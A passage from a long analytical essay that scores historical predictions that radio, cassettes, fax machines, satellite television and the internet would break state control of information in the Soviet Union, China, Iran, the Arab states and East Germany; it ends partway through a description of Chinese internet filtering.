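Glasnost also makes the timing hard to interpret. Jamming stopped just as Soviet newspapers began printing things that only foreign stations had reported before, and as the party was loosening its control of politics. Any of these changes could have contributed to the others. Ken Jowitt, a political scientist at the 2004 conference, thought internal corruption and Gorbachev's reforms were decisive. He added that private listening may even have helped the regimes by letting people feel they were resisting without doing anything in public. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, doubted that Radio Liberty had much influence on ordinary listeners, apart from its entertainment, but thought it had persuaded the party elite that the country needed fundamental change. If he was right, audience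 size was not the most important measure of the station's influence.

*Essays on political economy*, a 2016 MIT thesis by Garcia-Arenas, compares Russian districts where ionospheric conditions made Radio Liberty easier or harder to receive. Because those conditions are unrelated to voters' views of communism, the comparison partly avoids the problem that people who chose to listen may already have opposed it. In the Russian presidential election of June 1991, better reception was associated with significantly more support for Yeltsin and significantly less for the communists, and placebo tests supported the result.

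The method depends on ionospheric conditions being unrelated to anything else that shaped votes, such as latitude or distance from Moscow. It also measures a late episode, when nobody was jamming the station and voters already had a real choice, so it can't show that thirty-five years of jammed broadcasts weakened the system. But Yeltsin's victory gave the Soviet government a rival in its own capital six months before the state dissolved, so broadcasts that measurably increased his support also contributed measurably to the outcome.

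### North Korea, and the cuts since 2025

The contest between shortwave radio and jamming continues in North Korea. The government supplies radios fixed to official stations, makes people register other sets and punishes foreign listening severely. Lehtoranta lists it among the countries that were still jamming in 1996, along with China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and Vietnam. Refugees describe listening in secret, but nobody can run a representative survey inside the country, so it is impossible to judge how many people foreign broadcasts reach there. Since 1996, governments have also tried to jam Starlink's satellite internet.

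Shortwave can get past a hostile government for decades, but only while another government keeps paying for the transmitters. Lately the governments that fund the broadcasts have done them the most harm. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency that funds the VOA, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia to shrink to the minimum the law requires. Managers put nearly all the VOA's staff on leave the next day, and much of its output stopped. The agency also moved to end its grants to the other two. Court rulings slowed the cuts, but Radio Free Asia, which had broadcast to North Korea in Korean, suspended its news operation at the end of October. South Korea's intelligence service had already halted its own broadcasts to the North in July.

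### The scores

The scores below are based on the Soviet Union. East Germans could pick up West Berlin's stations without shortwave and later watched West German television, so their case provides little evidence about shortwave.

| Prediction | Kind of claim | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio will carry foreign news over every frontier (1936) | Reach | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |
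| Governments will be unable to keep facts from their people (1936) | Control | False | False |
| Radio insulates nations from one another (1945) | Control, from a sceptic | True | True |
| Western stations will reach the Soviet public (1953) | Reach | Impossible to judge | True |
| Radio will help to overthrow the Soviet regime (1953) | Regime | False | False |

Arnheim's claim about reach is hard to judge because nobody had measured a Soviet audience by 1961. His claim about control failed more clearly. In 1946 most Soviet households had the single wired station, and even in the 1980s Western radio reached only about a quarter of adults in a given week. Crises were brief exceptions. In one survey, 36% of Soviet respondents had first heard of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster from Western radio, more than had first heard of it from Soviet television.

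Orwell did not offer his remark as a forecast, but it holds up as one about state control. If he meant that foreign broadcasts would not get through at all, he was wrong by about 1970, when the first rough estimates put the VOA's weekly audience at 23% despite jamming.

Poland's government came closest to losing control of information. Radio Free Europe estimated from its own surveys that 40% to 50% of Polish adults listened regularly for most of the period from the early 1960s, and that nearly 70% did after the government declared martial law in December 1981. A prediction that shortwave radio would defeat state control of information would have been at least partly true of Poland in the early 1980s.

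The regime claim of 1953 fails because the Soviet Union lasted another 38 years, and the rules allow only 25. The same prediction made in 1985 would be scored "true" for the Soviet Union, with Garcia-Arenas's thesis as the only quantitative support.

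## Cassettes, photocopiers and fax machines

Recording a cassette takes only a recorder and a blank tape, without the masts, engineers and government funding that a shortwave station needs. Anyone who owns a recorder, photocopier or fax machine can copy or send material, so a censor has no single transmitter to jam. But an audience is not guaranteed, because how far a speech or leaflet spreads depends on how many people own a machine and whether they trust each other enough to pass on something that could send them to prison.

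Soviet dissidents were privately copying banned material long before they had modern equipment. *Samizdat*, or self-publishing, usually meant typing a text through several sheets of carbon paper and giving the copies to friends, who retyped it. *Magnitizdat* was the same practice using magnetic tape.

A made-up example shows why trust matters. Suppose everyone who copies a forbidden tape offers it to five friends, and 30% of them have a recorder and are willing to make copies. Each copier then produces 1.5 new copiers on average, and the twentieth round of copying alone involves more than 3,000 people. If well-publicised arrests halve that share to 15%, each copier produces only 0.75 new ones, and a chain that starts with one person dies out after about four people on average, even if the police never find a copy.

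A fax machine scans a page and sends it over an ordinary telephone line to a second machine, which prints it. The sender needs only a number and can be safely abroad, but the page comes out in somebody's office, where a colleague or a guard may get to it first. The telephone exchange can also log the call.

### Locking up the machines

Communist governments dealt with copying mainly by controlling the equipment. Romania had some of the strictest rules. A 1983 decree made people register their typewriters with the police and hand in a sample of the type. Worn or crooked letters make each machine's print slightly different, so the police could compare an anonymous leaflet with the samples on file. They could also refuse anyone they considered dangerous permission to own a typewriter.

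Soviet institutions kept their photocopiers behind locked doors and recorded who used them. Cobb Technologies, an American office-equipment dealer, describes "heavily-guarded vaults" in its history of the copier, which lists a Los Angeles Times report among its sources.

The state needed no new law to control telephone lines, because it already owned them. A government that runs the exchange can listen to a line, cut it, or make callers go through an operator to reach another country. State ownership was common in the West too, as the American banker Walter Wriston noted in *The Twilight of Sovereignty*. The book repeats a story that English kings wanted control of the post so that they could steam open letters.

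All this made ordinary office work slower, which is why the dictator's dilemma seemed to apply to copiers and telephones so directly.

### Khomeini's cassettes

The most successful use of cassettes, photocopiers and fax machines came before most of the predictions about them. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the opposition to Iran's shah, spent 13 years in exile in Iraq and moved to a village outside Paris in October 1978. His supporters recorded his sermons and statements, then carried the tapes into Iran or played them over the telephone to people who recorded them. They distributed copies through mosques and bazaars. Recordings suited the audience because more than half of Iranian adults could not read.

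The shah's government could hardly confiscate cassette players, because people used them to play pop songs. The players were common in Iranian towns, but there is no reliable count of the tapes or of the people who heard them. Counting the players would not show how many people listened, because one machine could serve a whole mosque. It is therefore impossible to judge whether the tapes reached a tenth of adults every week. The mosques also provided large groups of people who already trusted each other, which were harder to get than recorders.

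The tapes helped Khomeini's movement win, but other events were at least as important. Strikes crippled the oil industry in the autumn of 1978, enormous crowds marched that December, and on 11 February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral. Cassettes may have helped bring people onto the streets, but they do much less to explain the army's decision.

Censorship continued after the revolution. The new Islamic Republic closed dozens of newspapers in its first year and later banned home video cassettes for about a decade. Iranians kept copying forbidden tapes, now of pop singers who had fled to Los Angeles. A prediction in 1975 that cassettes would end state information control in Iran would have been wrong, even though the Shah's government fell within four years.

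### From Shanor to Wohlstetter

Such predictions about the Soviet Union became common in the 1980s. *Next, Magnitizdat* (Laber, 1985), published in the New York Times on 24 March 1985, reviewed *Behind the Lines*, Donald Shanor's book on Soviet censorship. Shanor believed that in the long run Moscow would not be able to control the private use of new technology, including cordless telephones no larger than a wristwatch that could dial receivers abroad directly. Laber, who ran the human rights group Helsinki Watch, called this view optimistic and hoped it was right.

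Reagan gave his Guildhall lecture on 13 June 1989, nine days after Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. LBC/IRN's *Ronald Reagan speech at Guildhall in London* (1989), the catalogue entry for a radio recording, gives the lecture's title as "The Triumph of Freedom". *Machine Politics* (Turner, 2019) quotes him as predicting, "The Goliath of totalitarianism will be brought down by the David of the microchip." Reagan also expected the communications revolution to do more for human freedom than armies or diplomacy.

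Reagan applied the same confidence to China. Cook (1989), in *Former President Reagan speech supporting Chinese protests*, reported his warning that the spirit of democracy, once loose, cannot be bottled up again. That evening's edition of The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, an American television news programme, carried his remark that Beijing had not learned that "you can't massacre an idea". The programme also reported that Chinese state television had broadcast wanted notices for 21 student leaders and asked citizens to turn them in.

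In a July 1990 speech in Prague, "The Fax Shall Make You Free", the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter went into more detail about how the technology would work. His audience was leaders of democratic movements from the Soviet republics and eastern Europe. The speech was first published when Zarate and Sokolski (2009) included it in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta.

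Wohlstetter argued that personal computers, modems, copiers and fax machines had ended the isolation that made resistance seem hopeless. A dissident who learns that thousands of others feel the same way has more reason to take risks. His argument concerns the last of the five points of control, the state's control over people's ability to pass news on and act on it together. Foreign radio did less to weaken that control.

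The economic half of the argument illustrated the dictator's dilemma with a recent example. Gorbachev had just tried to persuade American executives in San Francisco to invest, and Apple's chairman, John Sculley, had told reporters, "Without telephones and fax machines, we can't do business." Wohlstetter concluded that communist leaders who wanted growth would have to let millions, even tens of millions, of people have such machines. He said no Big Brother could then stop those people "learning and telling the truth". He said of China, "The Chinese old guard can't survive that truth."

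Wohlstetter was more careful in the speech than in its title. He gave most of the credit to the dissidents themselves and called Western radio essential. He conceded that the truth had not "yet" had its ultimate effect in China, and in his last line he said only that the fax "can" make you free. He also wanted his listeners and their Western backers to provide more copiers and fax machines for the opposition and to keep supporting Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty. In 1963 he had advised extreme scepticism whenever "sweeping predictions on any subject come tied to a prescription", and that advice largely applies to this speech.

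Turner writes that almost everyone at the time thought Reagan was right. One exception was Ronfeldt (1990), who warned in *Three Dark Pieces* that the information revolution might strengthen totalitarianism as well as liberal democracy. He said only that this "may" happen, so his warning cannot be judged right or wrong, but he raised a possibility that Reagan and Wohlstetter largely ignored.

### Faxes into China, 1989

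After the killings in Beijing, Chinese students abroad and their friends faxed foreign news reports to offices, hotels and universities in China. About 38,000 Chinese citizens were studying in the United States alone, according to Physics Today's *Far from Beijing, Chinese Students in US Fear for Future of Science*. Wohlstetter described students in Cambridge, Palo Alto, Hong Kong and Beijing talking to each other by modem and fax.

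Few people in China could receive a fax in 1989. The country had roughly one telephone line for every 200 people, and only a small fraction of those lines had a fax machine. The machines belonged mostly to government offices, foreign companies, big hotels and universities, so a fax usually arrived in a building where someone answered to the authorities. Even with 100,000 machines, each would have had to supply about 750 adults every week to reach a tenth of the adult population. Photocopying and word of mouth could spread a fax's contents further, but both put the person who passed them on at risk.

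Many Chinese families abroad had no fast way to communicate with relatives in China. The novelist Amy Tan, who had a half-sister in Beijing, told the NewsHour that she had been getting regular letters and that the latest had arrived about two weeks before the massacre.

Another guest that night, Richard Liu, a New York restaurant owner who also taught Chinese history, doubted that accurate news would change much in the short run. He said people in remote provinces might refuse to believe that soldiers had done such things in the capital, while others would know the official story was false but repeat it to avoid trouble now that the hardliners were in charge. Faxes could help convince people who doubted the news, but they did little for those who were afraid to contradict the official story. They got news past the official media to some well-placed people in the cities, but the party kept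 control of the army, the press and the police.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 Soviet hardliners put Gorbachev under house arrest at his holiday home in Crimea. The next day their committee announced that it had taken power. It sent tanks into Moscow and allowed only nine of the capital's newspapers to go on printing. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied the committee from the parliament building. His aides photocopied his decrees for the crowds outside, and they could fax them to other cities and to foreign newsrooms because the plotters had left the building's telephones working.

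Relcom, an email network that programmers in Moscow had started the year before, carried the same texts and collected reports from users in the provinces. It linked roughly 400 organisations in about 70 cities, many of them research institutes and new businesses, in a country of nearly 290 million people. Its connection abroad was so slow that staff asked well-wishers to stop clogging it with questions.

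Few citizens could have received an email or a fax. Far more heard the news from Radio Liberty and other stations, or from Soviet television, whose main evening bulletin on 19 August showed Yeltsin on a tank. Fax and email mattered because they reached editors and regional officials. Those who received Yeltsin's decrees early on knew that the committee did not control Moscow, and could print the decrees, read them out or at least delay obeying the committee's orders.

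The coup collapsed on 21 August, largely because military and security commanders would not storm the parliament. The machines helped Yeltsin's side during those three days, but Soviet censorship was already weak. In September 1989, according to History, committees of the Soviet legislature had approved a law allowing citizens to publish books, newspapers and magazines without prior permission. The legislature formally abolished censorship in June 1990. The plotters were trying to take back powers that the state had already given up, and by the time the tanks arrived, Moscow had independent newspapers, an independent radio station and an elected Russian president.

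### The scores

The marks below are the same after ten years and after twenty-five.

| Prediction | Kind of claim | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow will be unable to control private use of new technology (Shanor, 1985) | Control | Impossible to judge | Not covered |
| States will find it increasingly difficult to control information (Reagan, 1989) | Control | Impossible to judge | False |
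| The microchip will bring down totalitarianism (Reagan, 1989) | Regime | Impossible to judge | False |
| Governments that want growth will be unable to suppress the truth (Wohlstetter, 1990) | Control | Impossible to judge | False |
| China's old guard cannot survive the truth (Wohlstetter, 1990) | Regime | Not covered | False |

By the time the Soviet Union collapsed, about two and a half years after Reagan's lecture, Gorbachev's government had stopped trying to block most forbidden information. There is therefore no way to know whether copiers and fax machines would have defeated a Soviet Union that kept enforcing its rules. The Soviet marks may still look harsh given the collapse, and someone who counts giving up control as losing it could mark all three Soviet control claims true, but that would not show that the machines were responsible.

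Reagan's regime claim has a different problem. The government fell, but good evidence of what the microchip contributed is missing. Fund, in *There is no stopping the information revolution*, says that technology and the information it conveys contributed directly to the collapse. The quantitative evidence for that is thin. Kedzie compared email with democracy across countries in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union had gone, and Garcia-Arenas's thesis on Yeltsin's vote concerns radio. Reagan himself said in the same lecture that Gorbachev was "the Soviets' best and probably only hope to turn things around", which suggests that he did not expect the microchip to do the job alone. (East Germany, the other test case for predictions made before 1991, gets the same mark on this claim for the same reason.)

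Despite the uncertainty, people claimed a victory and tried to repeat it. In *The Net Delusion*, Morozov complains that Reagan's former lieutenants claimed to have won the "analog Cold War" and felt ready to win its digital equivalent.

The predictions are easier to judge for China because the same party still governs and still censors. China's experience is also a direct test of Wohlstetter's economic argument. China expanded its telephone network, as he said a government seeking growth would have to, and by 2000 it had well over a hundred million lines, many times the number in 1989. Its economy grew and it attracted foreign investment, but the government kept its controls on information.

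## Satellite and cross-border television

A television satellite can reach every home in a country at once. It orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where one circuit takes a day, so it stays at a fixed point in the sky. A ground station sends programmes up to the satellite, which sends them back down over an area, called its footprint, that can cover much of a continent. A household needs only a television, a dish pointing at the satellite and a box that turns the signal into pictures.

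A satellite signal is hard to block over a whole country. A dish gathers radio waves from one small patch of sky, so it picks up little noise from a transmitter across town. Engineers can put a jammer on a tall building close to the viewers, but it covers only part of a city. They can also beam noise up at the satellite, which then relays it along with the programme. This spoils the channel in neighbouring countries too, and often other channels that share the same equipment, so the satellite's owner and foreign governments complain.

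Governments can act against the equipment and companies behind satellite television more easily than they can block the signal. Police can spot dishes on roofs and raid the shops that sell them. Where one dish feeds a whole block by cable, officials can threaten the cable operator. The satellite's owner can drop a channel, which matters a great deal when most dishes point at the same satellite. In mid-2010 the Voice of America's Persian television service lost its place on Hotbird, a satellite popular in Iran. Its weekly audience fell from about 20% of Iranians to 6.5% in 2011, then recovered to 21.4% in March 2012, soon after the service returned to Hotbird, according to *More Iranians Getting News From VOA* (2012), published by the BBG, the US agency that oversaw the station. Finally, if a channel's owner wants to do business in the country, the government can use that as leverage.

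Governments worried about satellite television before many people could watch it. In December 1982, when direct broadcasting to homes was still mostly experimental, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 37/92, *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982), by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. Under the resolution, a state planning such a service for another country should notify that country, consult it on request, and begin only on the basis of an agreement. The German law article *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen* (1984) notes that Western states voted against it.

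Some of the 107 governments that voted for the resolution may have cared more about culture or advertising revenue than about censorship, but the vote suggests that many believed the forecasts. The resolution did little to protect them, because it was not binding and left "unavoidable overspill" of a signal into other countries to the existing telecommunications rules.

### Murdoch and Star TV

Star TV began broadcasting across Asia from Hong Kong in 1991, with four channels in English, including BBC news, and one in Chinese. Its founder, Richard Li, expected viewers to subscribe. Instead, tens of thousands of Chinese entrepreneurs put up cheap dishes, strung copper wire through the trees to their neighbours' homes and charged up to two dollars a month. This account comes from *Rupert's Adventures in China* (Dover, 2008), a memoir by a former executive of Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation.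 Li gave up on subscriptions and encouraged the piracy, hoping to sell advertising. In July 1993 Murdoch bought 64% of the company for $525 million.

On 1 September 1993 Murdoch told advertising executives in London that George Orwell had been wrong about mass communications in *1984*. He said advances in telecommunications had "proved an unambiguous threat to totalitarian regimes everywhere". He argued that fax machines let dissidents bypass the state's newspapers, direct-dial telephones made private conversation hard to control, and satellite broadcasting allowed "information-hungry residents of many closed societies" to bypass state television.

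Dover later heard that China's premier, Li Peng, was furious. Early in October the government banned individuals and state workplaces from using dishes, unless they could not get normal television or needed satellite programmes for work. Poole (1993) reported in *Peking censors dished by satellite TV* that individuals faced fines of up to 5,000 yuan, somewhat more than the price of a dish, and workplaces up to 50,000.

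Judging by the timing, Murdoch's speech probably hastened the ban, but a crackdown was likely anyway. China had already restricted dishes in 1991. Dover's contacts told him that the security services had been angry since Star's launch, because Li had led officials to expect a signal that covered only the southern coast.

At first the ban looked unenforceable. Former defence factories made dishes and state-owned shops sold them, so parts of the state were profiting from the trade it had just forbidden. That December a clerk in one such shop offered to install a dish for a reporter and said, "The government has no way to control this" (*Satellite Broadcasts Create Stir Among Asian Regimes*, The Christian Science Monitor).

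The clerk was too confident. Many dishes disappeared, and by about 1996 Star was officially available only in places such as tourist hotels and foreigners' housing, according to China Economic Review's *Of gates and gatekeepers*. An executive at CTN, another satellite broadcaster, admitted that its penetration in China was "close to zero". Officials also limited foreign programmes on Chinese stations to 40 minutes between 6 and 10 p.m.

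Murdoch, meanwhile, was trying to repair relations. He visited China and India in February 1994, heard complaints about the BBC and promised to "make peace". Within weeks Star agreed to drop BBC news from its broadcasts to China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Eyal, in *Look what happened in Asia*, accepted that the decision made commercial sense, since Star could replace the BBC with a film channel aimed at Taiwan. TIME's *Testing Beijing's Limits* says China's leaders insisted on the removal after the BBC showed a programme critical of Mao Zedong. Both may be right, because Star had less reason to keep a channel that attracted few advertisers. Either way, China did not have to jam the satellite signal to get BBC news taken off it. Murdoch's publishing company later dropped a book by Chris Patten, Hong Kong's last British governor.

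News Corporation also helped to create Phoenix, a Chinese-language channel that the Chinese government found more acceptable. China's next premier, Zhu Rongji, said publicly that he was a fan of one of its newscasts.

By 1999 people were again widely ignoring the rules. Cable stations commonly relayed foreign channels, so viewers without a dish could watch *Baywatch*. In May, a month before the tenth anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, the authorities reportedly ordered dozens of these stations to stop, and the television news showed police seizing dishes. The Beijing Daily reprinted the 1993 ban. A media consultant quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *China Launches Get-Tough Policy on Foreign Satellite TV Programming* called such crackdowns "periodic".

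The consultant was right, and enforcement soon slackened. In December 2004 a Chinese newspaper complained that people in Beijing could easily have an illegal dish installed, according to *Xinhua Article Questions Lack of Enforcement of Satellite Reception Censorship Regulations* (2004) by CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China. The following year regulators blocked a News Corporation channel after finding that the company had supplied programmes to local cable operators without permission. They also froze approvals for new foreign satellite channels, according to CECC's *Government Regulators Block Foreign Access to China's Media Market* (2005).

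Foreign television got past the ban for over a decade, but it was mostly entertainment. The rules that CECC quotes barred foreign news channels from domestic distribution "in principle" and admitted only companies "friendly towards China". Even the broadcasters' own audience figures were small for China, although both companies sold advertising and had a strong reason to estimate high. Star counted 4.8 million Chinese households in 1993, less than 2% of the total. Phoenix claimed 45 million viewers in 1999, or about 5% of adults.

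The dictator's dilemma was also much less acute for television. A country needs telephones to trade, but its economy can grow without foreign television. Singapore, one of the richest places in Asia, banned private satellite dishes in the early 1990s, as did Malaysia and Vietnam.

### Dishes in Iran

Iran's parliament banned satellite dishes in 1994. Police raided homes to remove the equipment, and engineers jammed the signals. A large part of the population watched anyway, including some legislators, according to AGSIW, a Washington research institute. In a survey reported by Al Bawaba's *Iran* (2000), 29% of respondents had a satellite connection. Only 6% said fear of punishment had kept them from getting one.

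Later figures are mostly higher. BBG's *Iran Media Use 2012* (2012) reports a Gallup telephone survey from March 2012 that found dishes in 26% of homes, up from 16% in 2008, and about a third of Iranians watching satellite television every week. More people said they watched than said they had a dish, so some were probably watching at a neighbour's home or not admitting to the interviewer that they owned one. The state broadcaster's own researchers put the audience at 42%, according to Business Recorder's *More than 40 percent of Iranians watch illegal satellite channels*.

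In July 2016 the Basij, a state militia, bulldozed about 100,000 confiscated satellite dishes in Tehran. Its commander blamed satellite channels for divorce and addiction (Forrester, 2016, *Iran bulldozes 100,000 satellite dishes*). At the time, the culture minister said that 70% of Iranians owned a dish (The Christian Science Monitor, *Why did Iran destroy 100,000 satellite dishes?*). If that figure was right, the Basij destroyed well under 1% of the country's dishes.

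It is much less clear whether most Iranians regularly get their news from satellite television, because two surveys from 2023 disagree widely. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Media 2023* (Maleki 2023) reported that 35% of literate adults often used satellite television for news and another 26% sometimes did. *The Raisi Period* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay 2024) found that only about 27% used satellite channels "a lot" or "somewhat". It also found that 74% got news from state television, while only 36% of Maleki's respondents watched the state broadcaster at least sometimes.

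Both surveys have an obvious weakness. About three-quarters of Maleki's respondents found the online questionnaire through Psiphon or Lantern, two programs for getting round internet filters. Weighting the answers could not correct for recruiting so many people who already evade censorship. Gallagher and colleagues had strangers telephone people, mostly on landlines, and ask about something illegal. To check whether fear affected the answers, they also asked some political questions in a way that concealed individual responses. The results hardly changed, but the test did not cover satellite viewing. The true figure probably lies between the two surveys' estimates, but it could be above or below half.

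Iran is still trying to stop the broadcasts. In 2026 its intelligence ministry banned several Persian-language Christian satellite channels as "hostile" and warned that anyone cooperating with them could be prosecuted under recently widened espionage laws, according to Evangelicals Now's *Iranian Christians ‘courageous’ despite new TV bans* (2026). The threat is aimed at people who deal with the stations, who are easier to intimidate than the whole audience.

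### Al Jazeera and its rivals

Until the 1990s most Arabs watched television news from their own government, much of it about the ruler's meetings. The BBC started an Arabic television service in 1994 with money from Orbit, a Saudi-owned company. Orbit pulled out in April 1996 after the BBC showed a programme critical of Saudi Arabia, much as Star had dropped the BBC in China. But this time another ruler, the emir of Qatar, provided about $137 million for a new channel, Al Jazeera. It hired many of the BBC's journalists and went on air that November.

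Al Jazeera interviewed dissidents and Israeli officials, and let callers insult presidents live. It broadcast in its viewers' own language, which Star's news had never done for the Chinese. In polls that the political scientist Shibley Telhami ran in six Arab countries in 2008, about half of respondents named Al Jazeera as the channel they watched most for international news.

Several governments closed Al Jazeera's offices or recalled their ambassadors from Qatar, and Saudi pressure kept many advertisers away. Saudi investors, who already owned the entertainment and news channel MBC, backed Al Arabiya in 2003 as a direct rival in news. Arab states also controlled the main satellites, so they could decide which channels stayed on them. They owned Arabsat jointly, with Saudi Arabia as the largest shareholder, and Egypt had launched its own Nilesat in 1998. In 2008 Arab information ministers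 adopted a charter that encouraged governments to withdraw the licences of channels that threatened "social peace", though Qatar refused to endorse it.

Egypt used this power during the uprising of January 2011, when Nilesat dropped Al Jazeera. Several other Arab channels responded by carrying its broadcasts. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar and demanded that it close Al Jazeera. The channel was still on air when they ended the boycott in 2021.

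Arab governments lost their monopolies on television news, but viewers mostly ended up choosing between channels funded by different governments. Al Jazeera covered Egypt and Saudi Arabia much more critically than it covered Qatar, which funded it.

### West German television in the East

The best evidence of what foreign television does to people's politics comes from East Germany, where people could watch West German television with an ordinary aerial. Party youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials pointing west after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, but the campaign was so unpopular that the government soon abandoned it. By the 1980s, between 85% and 90% of East Germans regularly watched West German television. About a tenth of the population couldn't receive it because they lived too far away or behind hills that blocked the signal. Many of them lived in and around Dresden, in the Elbe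 valley, which other East Germans called the "valley of the clueless".

In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Kern and Hainmueller used this accident of geography much as Garcia-Arenas later used ionospheric conditions to study Radio Liberty. They analysed a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, that East Germany's youth research institute conducted between November 1988 and February 1989. In the Dresden district, 64% never watched West German television, compared with only 2% in the seven other districts. East Germans moved to another county about once in a lifetime, so few could have moved to or from the Dresden area because of the reception.

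Young people outside the Dresden district felt slightly more attached to East Germany than those inside it, by about 0.14 points on a four-point scale. Living outside the district led only about two-thirds of them to watch West German television, since some would have watched anywhere and a few would never have watched. If television caused the whole difference, its effect on those two-thirds was about 0.2 points (0.14 divided by two-thirds). Adjusting for age, sex and family background gave effects of 0.19 to 0.26 points on attachment to the country, belief in Marxism-Leninism, and approval of how the state used its power. Kern and Hainmueller put the increase in support for the regime at 11% to 15%.

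West German television apparently made East Germany easier to live in. In one study, access to it raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, the largest effect in the study. It may also have made the West less appealing by showing crime and unemployment there, but that effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

Applications to emigrate support the same conclusion. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Within the district, counties with no reception had more than twice the application rate of counties with at least some. Television was not the only influence, because East Berlin had excellent reception but the second-highest rate.

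Local officials noticed the effect too. In the town of Weissenberg, residents put up an illegal satellite dish, and the mayor and local party begged the authorities to leave it alone. They reported that people were "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. In August 1988 the party leadership legalised almost all private dishes.

The study's findings have limits. It covers mainly young people in the last year of a dictatorship. Some of the discontent around Dresden may have come from knowing that people elsewhere had better television, so the comparison may partly measure envy. Contentment also did not guarantee loyalty, since the Wall fell nine months after the survey ended.

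Many scholars believed that West German news had helped to bring down the East German regime by showing East Germans that protests elsewhere were succeeding. According to The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), Kern compared areas with and without reception and concluded that the broadcasts had not helped to spur the revolution. Dresden, one of the areas without reception, had violent clashes at its main station on 4 October 1989, days before the decisive march in Leipzig.

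However, a comparison between regions can miss effects on the whole country. On the night of 9 November, West German television reported that the gates in the Wall were open when most were still shut. The report helped draw crowds to the crossings, and the guards let them through. Television may have mattered a great deal in Berlin that night without making protest more likely in one county than in another.

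### The scores

Murdoch named no country in his 1993 speech, so China and Iran serve as the test cases, each rated as of 2003 and 2018. The Arab states, rated at the same dates, are an extra check on his word "everywhere". For East Germany, the ratings are for a hypothetical forecaster who made the same three claims about West German television in 1965. Where the two ratings differ, the earlier one comes first.

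| Country | Reach | Control | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | False, then impossible to judge | False | False |
| Iran | True | False, then impossible to judge | False |
| Arab states | True | Partly true | False, then impossible to judge |
| East Germany | True | True | False |

China's later mark for reach reflects the lack of a good count of illegal viewers by 2018. Iran's later mark for control reflects conflicting surveys. The rulers of Tunisia and Egypt fell in 2011, within Murdoch's longer deadline, but there is no good estimate of how much satellite television contributed.

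East Germany is the clearest case so far of a government losing control of information. A large majority of its people already watched West German television in the 1960s, when the authorities were still trying to discourage them, and the government lasted more than twenty years after that.

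## The internet against national filtering

A satellite dish picks up whatever the satellite sends, but an internet user has to request each page, and both the request and the reply cross networks that a government can license and inspect. Many of the people who knew the internet best still expected the way it moves data to defeat censorship.

### Routing around damage

In 1964 Paul Baran, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, designed a network that could go on carrying orders after a nuclear attack. It had no central switching station for an enemy to destroy. Computers would cut each message into packets, label each packet with the sender's and recipient's addresses, and pass it on over any link that still worked. Elmer-Dewitt's *First Nation in Cyberspace*, published in TIME in December 1993, traced the internet's technology to this design and said that "you couldn't destroy it if you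 tried". It also quoted John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group: "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it."

People have quoted that sentence against governments ever since, but Gilmore meant something narrower. O'Toole (2021), in *Quote*, found it in Howard Rheingold's book *The Virtual Community*, published in September 1993. In TIME it referred to local network managers who were trying to get rid of the raunchier discussion groups. Gilmore later told Giganews that he was talking about Usenet, a collection of discussion groups that computers copied from one another. The sentence was correct about Usenet, because if a computer took three feeds and one left out a message, the message still arrived through the other two.

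Gilmore's fellow co-founder John Perry Barlow did make a prediction about governments. *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) was a response to a new American law against indecency online, but it listed China first among seven countries that were erecting "guard posts at the frontiers of Cyberspace". Barlow wrote that these might keep ideas out for a short time but would not work once digital media covered the world. He also told governments that they had no means of enforcement that internet users had reason to fear.

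Barlow argued that nobody can coerce identities in cyberspace because they have no bodies, but he seems not to have noticed how much he weakened this argument by conceding that "we continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". Governments could still arrest people who wrote online, as well as the managers of internet companies. By 2004 dozens of people were in Chinese jails for what they had written on the internet.

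### The way into China

The routing argument also assumes that another route always exists. This is usually true inside a country, but China deliberately kept few routes across its border. In February 1996, a week before Barlow's declaration, its government ordered all international traffic to use the gateways of the state telecommunications network. According to the text quoted by doc.surf, no "unit or individual" could set up any other channel. Doc.surf dates the start of the Great Firewall project to 1998.

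ChinaFile's *Censorship* points out that China still has relatively few gateways, and that few companies control the long-distance lines that connect to them. *Internet Censorship in China* (2011) mapped the network and found most of the filtering equipment at the border, with some in the provinces. Two carriers held about 64% of the 133 foreign links on that map, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes a circumvention tool. A packet from London may take many routes to China, but it will probably enter through one of those two carriers.

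### What happens to a request

When a student in Guangzhou tries to open the website of a banned foreign newspaper, the computer sends a query to the Domain Name System for the numerical address of the site's server. Filtering equipment monitors these queries. When it detects a banned name, it sends back a false address, which normally arrives before the true one, and the computer tries to connect to the wrong place. China has done this since at least 2002, according to *Mind the IP Gap* (2025). *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) explains that the false answers can also end up in the records of lookup services outside China, such as Google's and Cloudflare's.

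If the student gets the right address some other way, the filter may block the address itself by discarding all packets sent to it. This is simple but crude, because many unrelated sites can share one address, and the newspaper can move to another.

If the address isn't blocked, the browser starts an encrypted connection. Encryption hides the articles from anyone monitoring the connection, but the browser's first message usually gives the site's name in plain text, because a server that hosts many sites needs the name to identify which one the visitor requested. The filter compares that name with its blocklist.

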